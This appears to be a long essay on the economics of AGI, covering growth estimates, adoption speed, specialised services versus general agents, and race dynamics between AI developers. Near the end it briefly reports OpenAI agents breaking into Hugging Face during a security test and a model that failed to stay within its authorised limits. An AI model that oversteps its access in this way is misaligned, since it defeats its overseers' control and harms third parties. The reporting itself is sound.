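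The most important assumption is how many agents a given amount of computing power can run. Sytsma had no direct evidence for this number, so he varied it by a factor of 1,000. The second most important is the share of output that society spends on computing, which he varied from 0.3% to 10%.

Agent World also has no bottleneck tasks. Sytsma assumes that an agent can replace a person in any job, and that each agent is at least as productive as the average worker. He also assumes that people have solved the safety problems of autonomous AI and that the transition costs nothing. He presents the scenario as an upper bound. It estimates how much growth could come from removing the limit on the number of workers, but it isn't evidence about whether AI will remove that limit.

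In Agent World, replacing half of the researchers produces much less than half of the benefit. Growth far exceeds Tool World's only when agents make up more than 90% of the research workforce. Sytsma's model is therefore consistent with one part of the bottleneck argument, that most of the gain comes when automation is nearly complete.

### Acemoglu's low estimate

Tool World's extra 0.2 percentage points of annual growth are close to the best-known low estimate, from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu starts from the cost savings on individual tasks and adds them up for the whole American economy over ten years:

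1. AI could affect about 20% of work tasks.
2. For about 23% of these, using AI will be profitable within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of such a task, the average result of two experiments with writers and customer-support staff. Labour is slightly more than half of the total cost, so the total falls by about 14.4%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%, which is how much more the economy can produce with the same capital and labour after ten years.

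Higher productivity also encourages investment, which brings the gain in output to 0.9–1.6% over the decade. Wan and colleagues contrast this with a prediction by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI could bring sustained growth of 10–20% a year.

Some critics accept Acemoglu's method but not his numbers. According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel raised the estimate from less than 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points a year by making different empirical choices. Acemoglu's inputs have probably become too low as models have improved. But even if AI could affect 40% of tasks, using it paid off for half of them, and it saved half of the labour cost, productivity would rise by only about 5% over the decade, or 0.5% a year, far below Amodei's prediction.

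The more basic objection is to the premise that AI will do only a fixed list of today's tasks, about as well as it did in early experiments. People who expect AGI reject both parts of this premise. They expect the list to grow until it covers nearly all work, and AI to contribute ideas that raise productivity everywhere. Acemoglu considers such breakthroughs possible but unlikely to have a large effect within ten years. His estimate is therefore a forecast of what limited AI will do by the mid-2030s. Even if it proves accurate, it will be little guide to the effect of AGI, because he assumes that AGI won't arrive in time to matter.

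### How quickly firms can change

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even very capable AI would take decades to transform the economy. They think better models do little to speed up turning methods into reliable products or reorganising businesses to use them. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine.

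Their main precedent is electrification. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts, so they gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings, workers with different training, and managers who understood what the new layout made possible.

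AI should spread faster than that in some respects. A company can access an AI system over the internet the day it is released, without rewiring its building. An agent that can operate ordinary office software may require little reorganisation, because it can take an employee's place. It could also help write instructions, connect databases and train the remaining staff. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access is a poor measure of use. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

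An agent's ability to help with its own adoption also has limits. It can rewrite a hospital's software overnight, but it can't make the regulator approve the new version or persuade the hospital to accept liability for it. It could do the technical work of connecting to another company's proprietary system, but it would need the owner's permission.

The speed of adoption affects growth because growth is a yearly rate. Suppose free cognitive work would eventually raise output by 125%, as in the table above for an elasticity of one half. If this takes ten years, it adds about 8 percentage points to annual growth. If it takes forty years, it adds about 2 points, which would roughly double America's long-run growth rate but still be far below explosive growth. Even a hundredfold rise in output would have to happen within about 18 years to produce growth of 30% a year.

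Adoption would have to be very slow to hide the largest effects of AI on growth. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a ten-thousandfold increase in output spread evenly over 80 years. The economy would grow by about 12% a year, which doesn't meet their definition of explosive growth but is faster than China grew in most years of its boom. They think such a long delay is implausible because they expect at most 30 to 40 years between the first large economic effects of AI and full automation.

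Wan and colleagues describe the evidence so far as mixed. Several studies of specific kinds of work find that AI makes people meaningfully more productive, a few find that it doesn't, and the effect on productivity across the whole economy is faint. This is what Acemoglu, Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But both of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, including the one in which growth eventually explodes, also start with most of the gains still to come. Today's weak productivity figures are therefore good evidence that a boom hasn't begun, but much weaker evidence against one that starts when AI can do the last bottleneck tasks.

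## Whether one general system beats many specialised ones

Automating most tasks would have much the same effect on output whether one AI system did them all or a thousand systems did a few each. The value of automation therefore doesn't show that anyone needs a general system. A bank that wants to read invoices, detect fraud and answer customers could buy a specialised program for each task.

### The case for services

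The engineer Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), argued that AI could reach any level of capability as a collection of specialised services, which he called "comprehensive AI services". Customers pay for particular tasks, such as translating a contract or driving a car, and no single service needs every ability. Developers can build abilities separately and combine them as needed, so a driverless car that talks to its passengers would have components for vision, planning and speech. AI development is itself one of the services, so it can create new services when customers want something that no existing one provides. The collection can therefore keep growing until it covers everything a general system could do.

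Drexler thinks this arrangement has several practical advantages. Engineers can test each component separately, reuse the reliable ones in other products, and have independently built systems check each other's work. Specialisation should also save computing power, because developers who optimise a translation system for quality and cost will remove any computation that doesn't help it translate. Components optimised this way would have no computing power to spare for planning world domination.

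A service can still draw on broad knowledge. Drexler expected a translation system to benefit from learning history, psychology and chemistry, since people write about all of them. But he doubted that developers could train one undifferentiated system to do everything well. Researchers at the time had trouble transferring skills even between similar video games. He also thought components trained in different settings could make a combined system more robust. Children often chase balls in playgrounds but rarely across roads, so a driving system might benefit from a model of human behaviour that had learned from both settings.

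Drexler considers the complete collection of services to be general artificial intelligence itself. He also expects somebody to build a single general agent eventually, because so many people want to, but he disputes the claim that economic competition requires one. If each service can pay for itself, investors could automate the economy without risking a trillion dollars on a general system.

An undated forum post, *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, makes a similar case for individual firms. A competent data scientist uses the simplest model that does the job, and making a model larger brings diminishing returns. Engineers can write a set of tests for a program with three functions, but it's unclear what tests would be enough for a program meant to do anything. The post also argues that people and machines have different comparative advantages.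 A manufacturer can buy a vision system to inspect a million parts and keep its human planners, which costs far less than inventing a machine that can both inspect and plan.

This is good advice for most manufacturers, but the companies that might build AGI sell to thousands of firms and can spread the cost among them. The post concedes that software markets often reward the best product enormously, so a small improvement could be worth a lot to its developer. The argument for keeping the planners also depends on human planning being cheaper than machine planning, and a cheap enough AGI would change that.

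### Tools and agents

The best-known reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. A tool, such as a navigation app, produces information for a person to use, while an agent, such as a driverless car, acts on the information itself. Gwern argues that agents will win commercially because people want results. A traveller, for example, wants directions only as a means of arriving.

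A person who has to approve each action is also a bottleneck. If an analyst takes nine hours to prepare a decision and a manager takes one hour to approve it, an AI that did the analysis instantly would only cut the total from ten hours to one.

The person may also eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People's remaining contribution was mostly preparing opening moves before the game.

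Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose what to learn from. For example, a medical trial that can stop early, or move patients to the more informative treatment, often yields more information from the same number of patients than a trial with a fixed plan. An agent can also do anything a tool can, since it can report its answer without acting. But the agent has to learn when not to act, and its owner has to pay for the damage if it acts when it shouldn't.

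AI companies have clearly found a demand for agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, says companies are building agents because it makes commercial sense and users want them. It adds that developers can't reliably keep a model working only as a tool, because training it to be more effective also tends to make it behave more like an agent.

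Gwern's arguments for autonomy are strong against a plan in which people approve every step, but much weaker against Drexler's proposal, whose services can include agents with limited tasks. A trading program that buys shares within microseconds is an agent, even though it can't do unrelated work such as writing a letter. Gwern's reasons for wanting autonomy are good, but most of them apply equally to narrow systems.

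### Joining many tools together

A general system is more valuable when a job would otherwise require many specialised tools. An insurer might use one program to read a claimant's letter, a second to check the policy, a third to estimate the repair cost and a fourth to write the reply. If the letter mentions that the claimant's husband died in the accident, but the first program passes on only the date and the amount claimed, the fourth may write a cheerful reply. A single system that had read the letter could avoid this mistake even if no one had planned for it.

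Connecting the programs also takes work. Twenty programs have 190 possible pairs, and building a separate connection for each pair would be expensive. A common format reduces this to twenty connections but carries only the information its designers thought to include. Somebody also has to update all twenty programs and find out which one failed when the final result is wrong.

Drexler answers that coordination can be another service, which gives customers a single interface to all the others. But the coordinator has to know enough about each task to choose the right tool and notice a bad result, so it needs considerable breadth. *Orchestrating Intelligence*, an essay in Drexler's newsletter AI Prospects, accepts this and treats being a generalist as one more specialised role. The coordinator may still be mediocre at each task, just as a building contractor needs to know when a house requires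 an electrician but doesn't need to be one.

Unforeseen tasks are harder for specialised systems. Drexler pictures services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks. When a new task falls into a gap, a development service creates a tile for it, which takes data and computing power the first time. That is reasonable for a task that will recur a million times, but less attractive for someone who needs to compare two leases in different languages this afternoon and never again. A general model can try immediately, and if it does the job well enough, nobody has a reason to build the specialised service.

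### Economies of scope

Economies of scope are savings from having one system do many jobs instead of building a separate system for each. They depend on how much of what a model learns for one task helps with others. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post written about four years after Drexler's report, argues that his model left out foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on very varied data and then adapt cheaply to particular tasks.

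The post compares two imaginary economies. In the first, automating each task costs $1 trillion, so companies start with the most profitable tasks and reach the others slowly. In the second, a general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion. The first task costs the same to automate in both economies, but each later task costs a thousand times less in the second. Automation there would start after a long wait and then spread quickly. The post acknowledges that real progress is smoother than this, because each generation of models is somewhat more general than the last.

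A general model can cost less than a set of specialised ones if it is used for enough tasks. Suppose a general model costs $5 billion to train and $2 million to adapt to each task, while a specialised model costs $20 million per task. The general model saves $18 million per task, so it becomes cheaper overall above about 278 tasks.

| Number of tasks | One general model | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|
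| 100 | $5.2 billion | $2 billion |
| 278 | $5.6 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 1,000 | $7 billion | $20 billion |
| 18,796 | $42.6 billion | $375.9 billion |

The last row uses the number of tasks in the US government list that Wan and colleagues studied. That number exaggerates the advantage, because many of the tasks are similar and one specialised program could do several. Some are also physical, so neither kind of software could do them alone.

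The general model is also likely to cost more per query, because it performs calculations that a smaller model wouldn't need. If the difference is 0.1 cent per query, the savings from a specialised model cover its extra $18 million after 18 billion queries. That takes about a year at 50 million queries a day, but almost a thousand years at 50,000 a day. So a search engine or a payment network may have good reason to build its own model, but a law firm almost certainly doesn't.

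Running costs also affect whether the general model is worth training. If every task receives 9 billion queries over the model's lifetime, the extra running cost uses up half of the $18 million saving. The general model then needs 556 tasks instead of 278 to break even.

But that threshold matters only to whoever pays for the training. Once a general model is on the market, a customer with a single task compares $2 million plus the seller's fee with $20 million, and may choose the general model without valuing its breadth.

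Developers can also make a specialised model from a general one. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* predicts that companies will adapt a foundation model to a task and then compress it as far as they can without making it unacceptably worse. If compression costs $1 million and saves 0.1 cent per query, it pays for itself after only 1 billion queries. The post predicts that translation will need much less than the full model, while an AI chief executive might benefit from all the generality available. In this scenario the economy would contain many specialised systems, but most would be derived from a few general models, which only a few companies could afford to train.

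### How the two approaches have fared

Since 2019, general language models have taken over much of the work that developers used to build separate systems for, including translation, summarising and answering questions. This counts against Drexler's doubts about training one system for very different tasks. He was better at predicting how people would use AI. In Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits him with foreseeing that powerful AI would first arrive as a collection of interacting services. One general model can provide many of these services, so AI can be both general and a collection of services.

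Supporters of general systems often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research. Researchers repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but as computing became cheaper, programs that relied on search or learning overtook the ones built this way. It happened in chess, where a program using massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, and in Go about twenty years later. The same happened in speech recognition and computer vision.

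In Sutton's examples, general methods produced the winning systems, but the systems themselves were specialised. The computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess used special hardware and couldn't recognise speech. The examples are good evidence against programming a tax adviser by writing down everything that accountants know. They don't show whether a model trained only on tax cases would do worse than one also trained on unrelated text such as poetry, which depends on how much of the wider training transfers to tax.

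Specialised systems remain attractive where the data is unusual or where speed and cost matter most. Driverless taxis run on software built for driving, and DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. A chess program that runs on a phone can beat any grandmaster, so there is no reason to pay for a large language model to choose the moves. A general agent can also use such programs as tools.

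The recent case for specialisation concerns the models inside agents. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from Nvidia's research division, points out that agents spend much of their time on repetitive steps that use few of a large model's abilities, such as filling in a form or issuing a command to another program. The program receiving the command may accept only one format, so a model that can produce many formats has more ways to get it wrong. The researchers would use small models by default and call a large one only when necessary. They count a model as small if it runs at a practical speed on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

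By their estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. Developers can adapt it in a few hours of processor time. If a small model is 20 times cheaper to run and can handle 80% of an agent's requests, using it for those requests cuts the total running cost by 76%.

The evidence on quality is less convincing. The researchers report that xLAM-2-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at issuing commands to other software. Both rivals date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how small models compare with the large models of late 2026. The researchers also acknowledge considerable evidence that large models outperform small ones of the same generation, including small models trained from scratch for a specific task.

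Switching to a cheaper model may also cost more than it saves. In the earlier accounting example, the model cost $5 per task and a serious mistake cost $600. A model 20 times cheaper would save $4.75 per task. But if it made serious mistakes one percentage point more often, the extra mistakes would cost an average of $6 per task, and the employer would lose $1.25 per task by switching. Small models make more sense for requests where mistakes cost little or are easy to detect.

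Even supporters of small models keep a large model available. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, reserves large models for the hardest cases, such as many-step reasoning or judgements that affect safety. Some small models also need larger ones for training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a family of small models on answers that its larger R1 model had generated. A firm can similarly start with a general model, record how it handles each request, and use the records to train cheaper replacements. The firm would then spend less on the general model, but would need one again whenever the work changed.

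Yann LeCun and three colleagues reject generality as a goal. In a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in New Savanna's *The intelligent AI-based instruments of the future* (2026), they argue for specialisation and question whether humans are truly general. People's existing skills are specialised, and few surgeons can fly an airliner, but the same person could have trained for either job. An employer who needs new skills every year will pay for that ability to learn, even if each worker does only one job at a time.

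### Breadth, autonomy and skill

Customers can want breadth, autonomy or human-level skill without wanting the other two. A drug company may pay a lot for a program that predicts protein shapes better than any chemist, even if it can do nothing else and runs only when instructed. A trading firm needs a program that acts without waiting for approval. The owner of a five-person business may prefer one assistant that is fairly good at letters, accounts and advertising, because she has no time to choose and connect thirty better tools.

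OpenAI's charter defines AGI as combining skill, autonomy and generality, but today's sales don't show whether customers would pay for the combination. A company that spends $100,000 a year on Claude might use it only to write software. It would then be paying for skill and perhaps autonomy, and might switch to a cheaper, equally good specialised coding model.

Most jobs consist of many different tasks, so replacing a whole worker seems to require a system that can do all of them. Employers can also save salaries with narrow tools by reorganising jobs. Suppose narrow tools can do 19 of the 20 tasks in each of 20 similar jobs, and all the tasks take equal time. The employer can give the remaining tasks to one person and save 19 salaries. A general system that could also do that person's work would save only one more. A general system would be worth much more where the remaining tasks are hard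 to separate from the rest, as when a doctor has to examine a patient to decide what to ask next.

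## Whether the incentive is strong enough for someone to build it

A technology can be worth trillions of dollars to the world and still find no investors if they all expect to lose money. Several companies are trying to build AGI first, and most of them will spend the money without winning. Their leaders also think AGI could be extremely dangerous. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement, quoted in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Economists have tried to work out whether rational companies would go ahead anyway.

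### A contest in which the losers also pay

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, treat the race as an all-pay contest. Every team pays for its own research, but only the winner gets the prize. A team's chance of winning is

a × own spending ÷ (b + everyone's spending)

The number a is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows, and b measures how difficult the research is. If b is above zero, a team's chance of success can be lower than a even when it has no rivals. Each team tries to maximize its chance of winning, as long as it doesn't expect to lose money.

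Suppose the prize is worth $1 trillion, four equally good teams compete for it, and one of them is certain to win (a = 1 and b = 0). The teams keep raising their spending until they expect only to break even, which happens when their combined spending reaches $1 trillion. If they spend equal amounts, each pays $250 billion for a one-in-four chance of $1 trillion. The winner ends up $750 billion ahead, and each loser ends up $250 billion behind. The teams could also split the spending unequally and still expect to break even, so $250 billion is only the average.

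Teams may spend heavily even if they think they will probably fail. If there is only a 40% chance that any of the four succeeds, their total spending falls to $400 billion, and each team pays $100 billion for a one-in-ten chance of winning. They may also spend heavily on a distant prize. At a discount rate of 10%, a trillion dollars that arrives in ten years is worth $386 billion today, so four teams that were sure one of them would succeed would spend about $96 billion each. An observer therefore couldn't tell from spending of about $100 billion per team whether the teams thought AGI was close but unlikely, or certain but ten years away.

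The zero-profit result assumes that the teams care more about winning than about money. A team that wanted the largest profit would stop spending earlier, because each extra dollar adds less to its chances of winning than the one before. If all four teams did this, then by the same formula each would spend $187.5 billion, together three quarters of the prize, and expect a profit of $62.5 billion.

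When one team has better technology than the others, it should be the only one to spend anything. Suppose the leader's chance of success can reach 80% and its rival's only 60%. If the leader spends $800 billion, the rival would get back less than 75 cents on average for each dollar it spent, so it stays out. Naudé and Dimitri concluded that there would never be many serious competitors, perhaps half a dozen. But if the leader puts profit first, it spends less, which can leave room for a weaker team. Companies may also disagree about who is ahead, so several can each believe they should be the one to spend.

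### When to keep going

In the contest, each team decides once how much to spend, but AI research has gone on for seventy years. Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, ask how long a firm should continue. At any moment it can launch what it has, do more research or give up. A breakthrough suddenly raises the profit it could earn by launching, and a backlash, such as strict new regulation or a technical dead end, suddenly lowers it. The firm should launch once that profit is high enough to cover its past costs and the value of the option to wait, which it loses by launching.

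At 5% interest, research that costs $50 billion a year adds up to about $650 billion after ten years and $1.7 trillion after twenty. Gries and Naudé conclude that AGI will be too slow and expensive for most private firms, and that if anyone builds it, it will probably be a government or a giant such as Google or Alibaba. They don't estimate the cost, so this conclusion is a judgement and doesn't follow from their equations. OpenAI and Anthropic began as start-ups, although they now depend heavily on the largest technology companies.

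The history of AI is good evidence that a valuable goal doesn't guarantee investment. In 1973 the Lighthill report told the British government that no part of the field had produced the major impact researchers had promised, and funding collapsed. Investors returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, but these cost more than they earned, and hundreds of AI firms went bankrupt. Gries and Naudé date the next revival to around 2006, after breakthroughs in deep learning, the method behind today's models.

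AGI would have been enormously valuable in 1990 too, but investors had no reason to think anyone could build it. The incentive to invest therefore depends on whether AGI seems feasible, and if progress stalled for long enough, investors would probably stop funding it again.

### Why danger may not deter a builder

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition between AI teams affects safety. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses its safety level. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI doesn't cause a disaster equals the winner's safety level. A team has a reason to cut precautions if it hates to lose, but not if it doesn't care who wins.

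The table gives the chance of disaster when no team knows its own skill or any other team's. It assumes that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in skill.

| Number of teams | Losing is as bad as a disaster | Losing is half as bad as a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

More information can make the race more dangerous. If two teams that see losing as a disaster know each other's skill, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead.

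The teams in this model can't choose to stay out, so we can't use it to judge whether the danger would stop them from racing. Tan considers that decision and argues that a catastrophe that hurts everyone equally doesn't affect it. Suppose two countries can deploy AGI. The first to deploy gains $1 trillion if the system is safe and the second gains nothing, but there is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each country $20 trillion. The expected loss is $1.1 trillion for the country that deploys first and $2 trillion for the other. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but a country that is sure its rival will deploy should try to deploy first.

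Making the disaster worse doesn't reduce the incentive to go first. If it costs each country $200 trillion, going first means an expected loss of $19.1 trillion and going second a loss of $20 trillion. The difference is still $0.9 trillion, because the disaster costs a country the same whether it goes first or second.

This argument holds only if the rival will deploy regardless and its system would be just as dangerous. If one country could prevent the disaster by holding back, the harm would count against deploying. Tan cites a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. He attributes the difference from his own result to timing, because they model the choice before a race begins and he models a race already under way.

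Shareholders may have a separate reason to overlook the danger. Miller, in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, points out that a share is worthless to its owner if AGI destroys the value of money, whether by killing everyone or by making everyone rich. Investors therefore price shares as if this won't happen. Suppose that one design has a 5% chance of earning $2 trillion, which makes the company worth $100 billion. A riskier design has a 6% chance of earning the same amount and a 10% chance of causing human extinction. If people survive, the riskier design's chance of success is 6 in 90, so choosing it would raise the company's market value to $133 billion.

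The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply printed with Miller's chapter, accepts the logic but finds the scenario extreme, because it requires a single company to develop the whole system in one go and transform the world before anyone can react. Hanson also expected such a project to come from a private company. Most private companies have a controlling shareholder, who would probably care about surviving. OpenAI is still private, but Anthropic went public in November 2026, and the companies that spend most on data centres have been public for years.

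### Whether second place is worth anything

The countries in Tan's model race because the loser gets almost nothing. If second place were worth nearly as much as first, neither would gain much by rushing. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulates two economies, one of which starts with a lead in AI lasting three months to two years. The follower eventually caught up in 20–24% of the runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years in 39–62% of the runs, depending on the length of the lead and how quickly investment responded.

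These percentages depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew his assumptions, so they are not forecasts. One assumption is the annual rate at which a technological lead widens or shrinks by itself. He drew this rate uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so the lead widened by itself in about five eighths of the runs. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The case for winner-takes-all therefore depends largely on assuming that AI will rapidly improve itself and that rivals won't be able to copy the results.

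Rivals have copied quickly so far. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three months, which suggests that second place is currently worth a great deal. A company might still race to be first if it believes the lag will stop shrinking, or start growing, once AI does most of the research.

### What the spending shows

Sarma and colleagues estimate, from plans for 2025, that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. According to Tom's Hardware, the four companies' capital expenditure, mostly on data centres and chips, was about $410 billion in 2025, and after the first quarter of 2026 they planned to spend about $725 billion that year. By comparison, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade.

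People who expect AGI soon regard this spending as an informed bet by companies that have a lot to lose. The companies' spending for 2025 and 2026 comes to about $1.1 trillion. Suppose AGI is worth $6 trillion to its builder, as in the earlier break-even example. By the rough contest formula, companies that expect only to break even must then see about a 19% chance that one of them will build it. If they expect a profit, they must be more confident.

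But much of the investment could pay off without AGI. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, teams spend more if a failed attempt can produce something valuable. Adding a 50% chance of a lesser product worth $200 billion to the earlier 40% chance of a $1 trillion prize raises total spending from $400 billion to $500 billion. An 80% chance of an ordinary AI business worth $500 billion would justify $400 billion of spending even if AGI were impossible. Companies can also use their data centres to serve customers who only want to store files or run websites. So the 19% is too high if the companies expect substantial revenue from sources other than AGI.

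Some of the spending may also be defensive. A company with a $2 trillion business and a 10% chance of losing it to a rival's AGI should be willing to pay up to $200 billion to remove that risk, even if its own AGI would earn nothing new. Defensive spending is still some evidence about AGI, since nobody pays to guard against something they consider impossible. But if Google spends more because Microsoft did, and Microsoft then responds to Google, the second round of spending adds no new evidence about when AGI will arrive.

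Sarma and colleagues add that the companies making the largest investments often make the boldest predictions. A prediction can justify the spending, which others can then cite as support for the prediction. These companies also have huge profits and few equally attractive ways to invest them, so they may be spending more on AGI than their confidence in it would justify.

The spending could be a bubble, in which investors pay high prices mainly because they expect to sell at even higher ones. Investors were nervous by late 2026, when a missed revenue target at OpenAI set off a worldwide fall in AI shares. AGI could be possible even if the spending is a bubble, just as the failure of hundreds of AI firms in the 1980s didn't show that AI was a dead end. But a crash could delay AGI considerably. After the expert-systems bust, the next boom took more than fifteen years to begin. The next recovery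 might be faster, because the data centres would still exist and today's models already have paying customers.

### Whether rivals can stop together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

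*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with two companies. More development raises a company's profits but also risks a disaster that permanently ends everyone's profits. A company continues as long as the percentage gain in profit from another year of work exceeds that year's chance of disaster. For example, it continues if the gain is 8% and the risk is 5%, but stops if the gain later falls to 4% and the risk rises to 6%. Even a monopolist would develop the technology until it reached this point, so removing competition would reduce the incentive but not eliminate it.

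When a company has a rival, the result depends on what each can observe about the other. If each learns immediately when the other stops, both will stop at a definite point, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and no longer have to worry about falling behind. If they learn too late, both may race forever, which in this model makes disaster certain. They may also race forever if each thinks its rival is too likely to keep going whatever happens. Better monitoring can backfire at first, since a company that can watch its rival may prefer to let the rival stop first.

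Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion than Tan because, in their model, stopping can cause a rival to stop. This applies to AI companies only if they can verify that their rivals have stopped. A data centre is hard to hide, but an outsider can't easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Companies did stop some work voluntarily in 2026. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. In September it announced a broader pause. Reuters reported that it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. But by the end of the year it had released GPT-6.2. Tan had predicted that "warning shots", accidents too small to threaten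 humanity, would not end the race. OpenAI's pauses are consistent with that, though they also show that a company will accept a delay to fix a specific fault.

Amodei called for a more general slowdown in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators could provide the timely information that the companies Fudenberg and Koh describe need, but only if they are allowed to tell competitors what they see. The US government has shown little interest in enforcing a slowdown. President Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

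Governments and scientists have held back promising technologies before, so a technology's value doesn't guarantee that someone will build it. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and laboratories largely complied until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference the following year. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, decades after the first cloned sheep. But the halt in biology was short, and the expected profits from human cloning were never close to those from AGI.

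AGI may be easier to restrain in one respect, because few organisations can afford to build it. Gries and Naudé expect this to make coordination simpler, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. A government could also reduce the prize for winning the race. In Naudé and Dimitri's model of a contest between four teams, a 50% tax on the winner would cut total spending from $1 trillion to $500 billion, and where the research is difficult, a high enough tax would stop the teams from competing. Tan proposes making developers liable for the damage they cause and requiring the winner to share its gains. He concedes that nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but thinks the threat of liability could still deter a company from deploying a system it hasn't shown to be safe.

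## Whether general AI is possible in principle

The usual reason for thinking that a machine could do what a human mind does is that the human brain already does it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out two arguments of this kind premise by premise. Both conclude that people will build an AI at least as intelligent as the average human "before long", meaning within centuries, unless what he calls a defeater, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research, prevents it. Matching the average human is a much easier standard to meet than HLMI.

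### Copying a brain

The first argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

To emulate a brain, in Chalmers's sense, is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

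Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that the body's other organs all appear to be machines in this sense. Anyone who thinks the brain is different has to believe that something non-physical changes what it does. That is a stronger claim than that consciousness is non-physical, since a non-physical consciousness might have no effect on behaviour. Chalmers is sympathetic to the weaker claim and sees little evidence for the stronger one, though he doesn't regard the matter as settled.

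The second premise is more doubtful, mainly because of the words "before long". Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation divides the work into three parts: scanning a brain in fine detail, turning the scans into a working model, and running the model on a large enough computer. By 2024, researchers had mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. A wiring map also leaves out much of what a simulation would need, such as how each connection changes as the brain learns. These are problems of scale and measurement, so they are stronger reasons to doubt that emulation will come soon than to doubt that it is possible.

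If the first two premises hold, the third is hard to deny. An emulation of a good accountant would give roughly the answers she gives, so it could do her job. It might still fail HLMI's cost requirement if running it cost more than her salary. Chalmers also points out that making an emulation more accurate wouldn't make it more intelligent than the person it copies.

### What evolution shows

Chalmers's second argument has only two premises:

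1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people will be able to produce AI before long.

Evolution works by blind variation and selection. Engineers can plan, so they should be able to reach the same result much faster.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined an objection to this argument in 2012. Intelligent life might evolve on one suitable planet in ten or on one in a billion. Either way, everyone who asks how often it evolves lives on a planet where it did, so we can't infer from our own existence which number is right. If it's one in a billion, evolution may have needed luck that engineers can't count on.

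Other intelligent animals restore part of the argument. Octopuses and crows solve problems and use tools, but the last common ancestor of octopuses, crows and humans was probably something like a flatworm. Humans could still have asked this question if octopuses and crows had never become intelligent, so the selection effect doesn't explain their intelligence. If evolving a crow's intelligence from a flatworm's took extraordinary luck, it would be surprising for several separate lineages on one planet to have evolved something similar.

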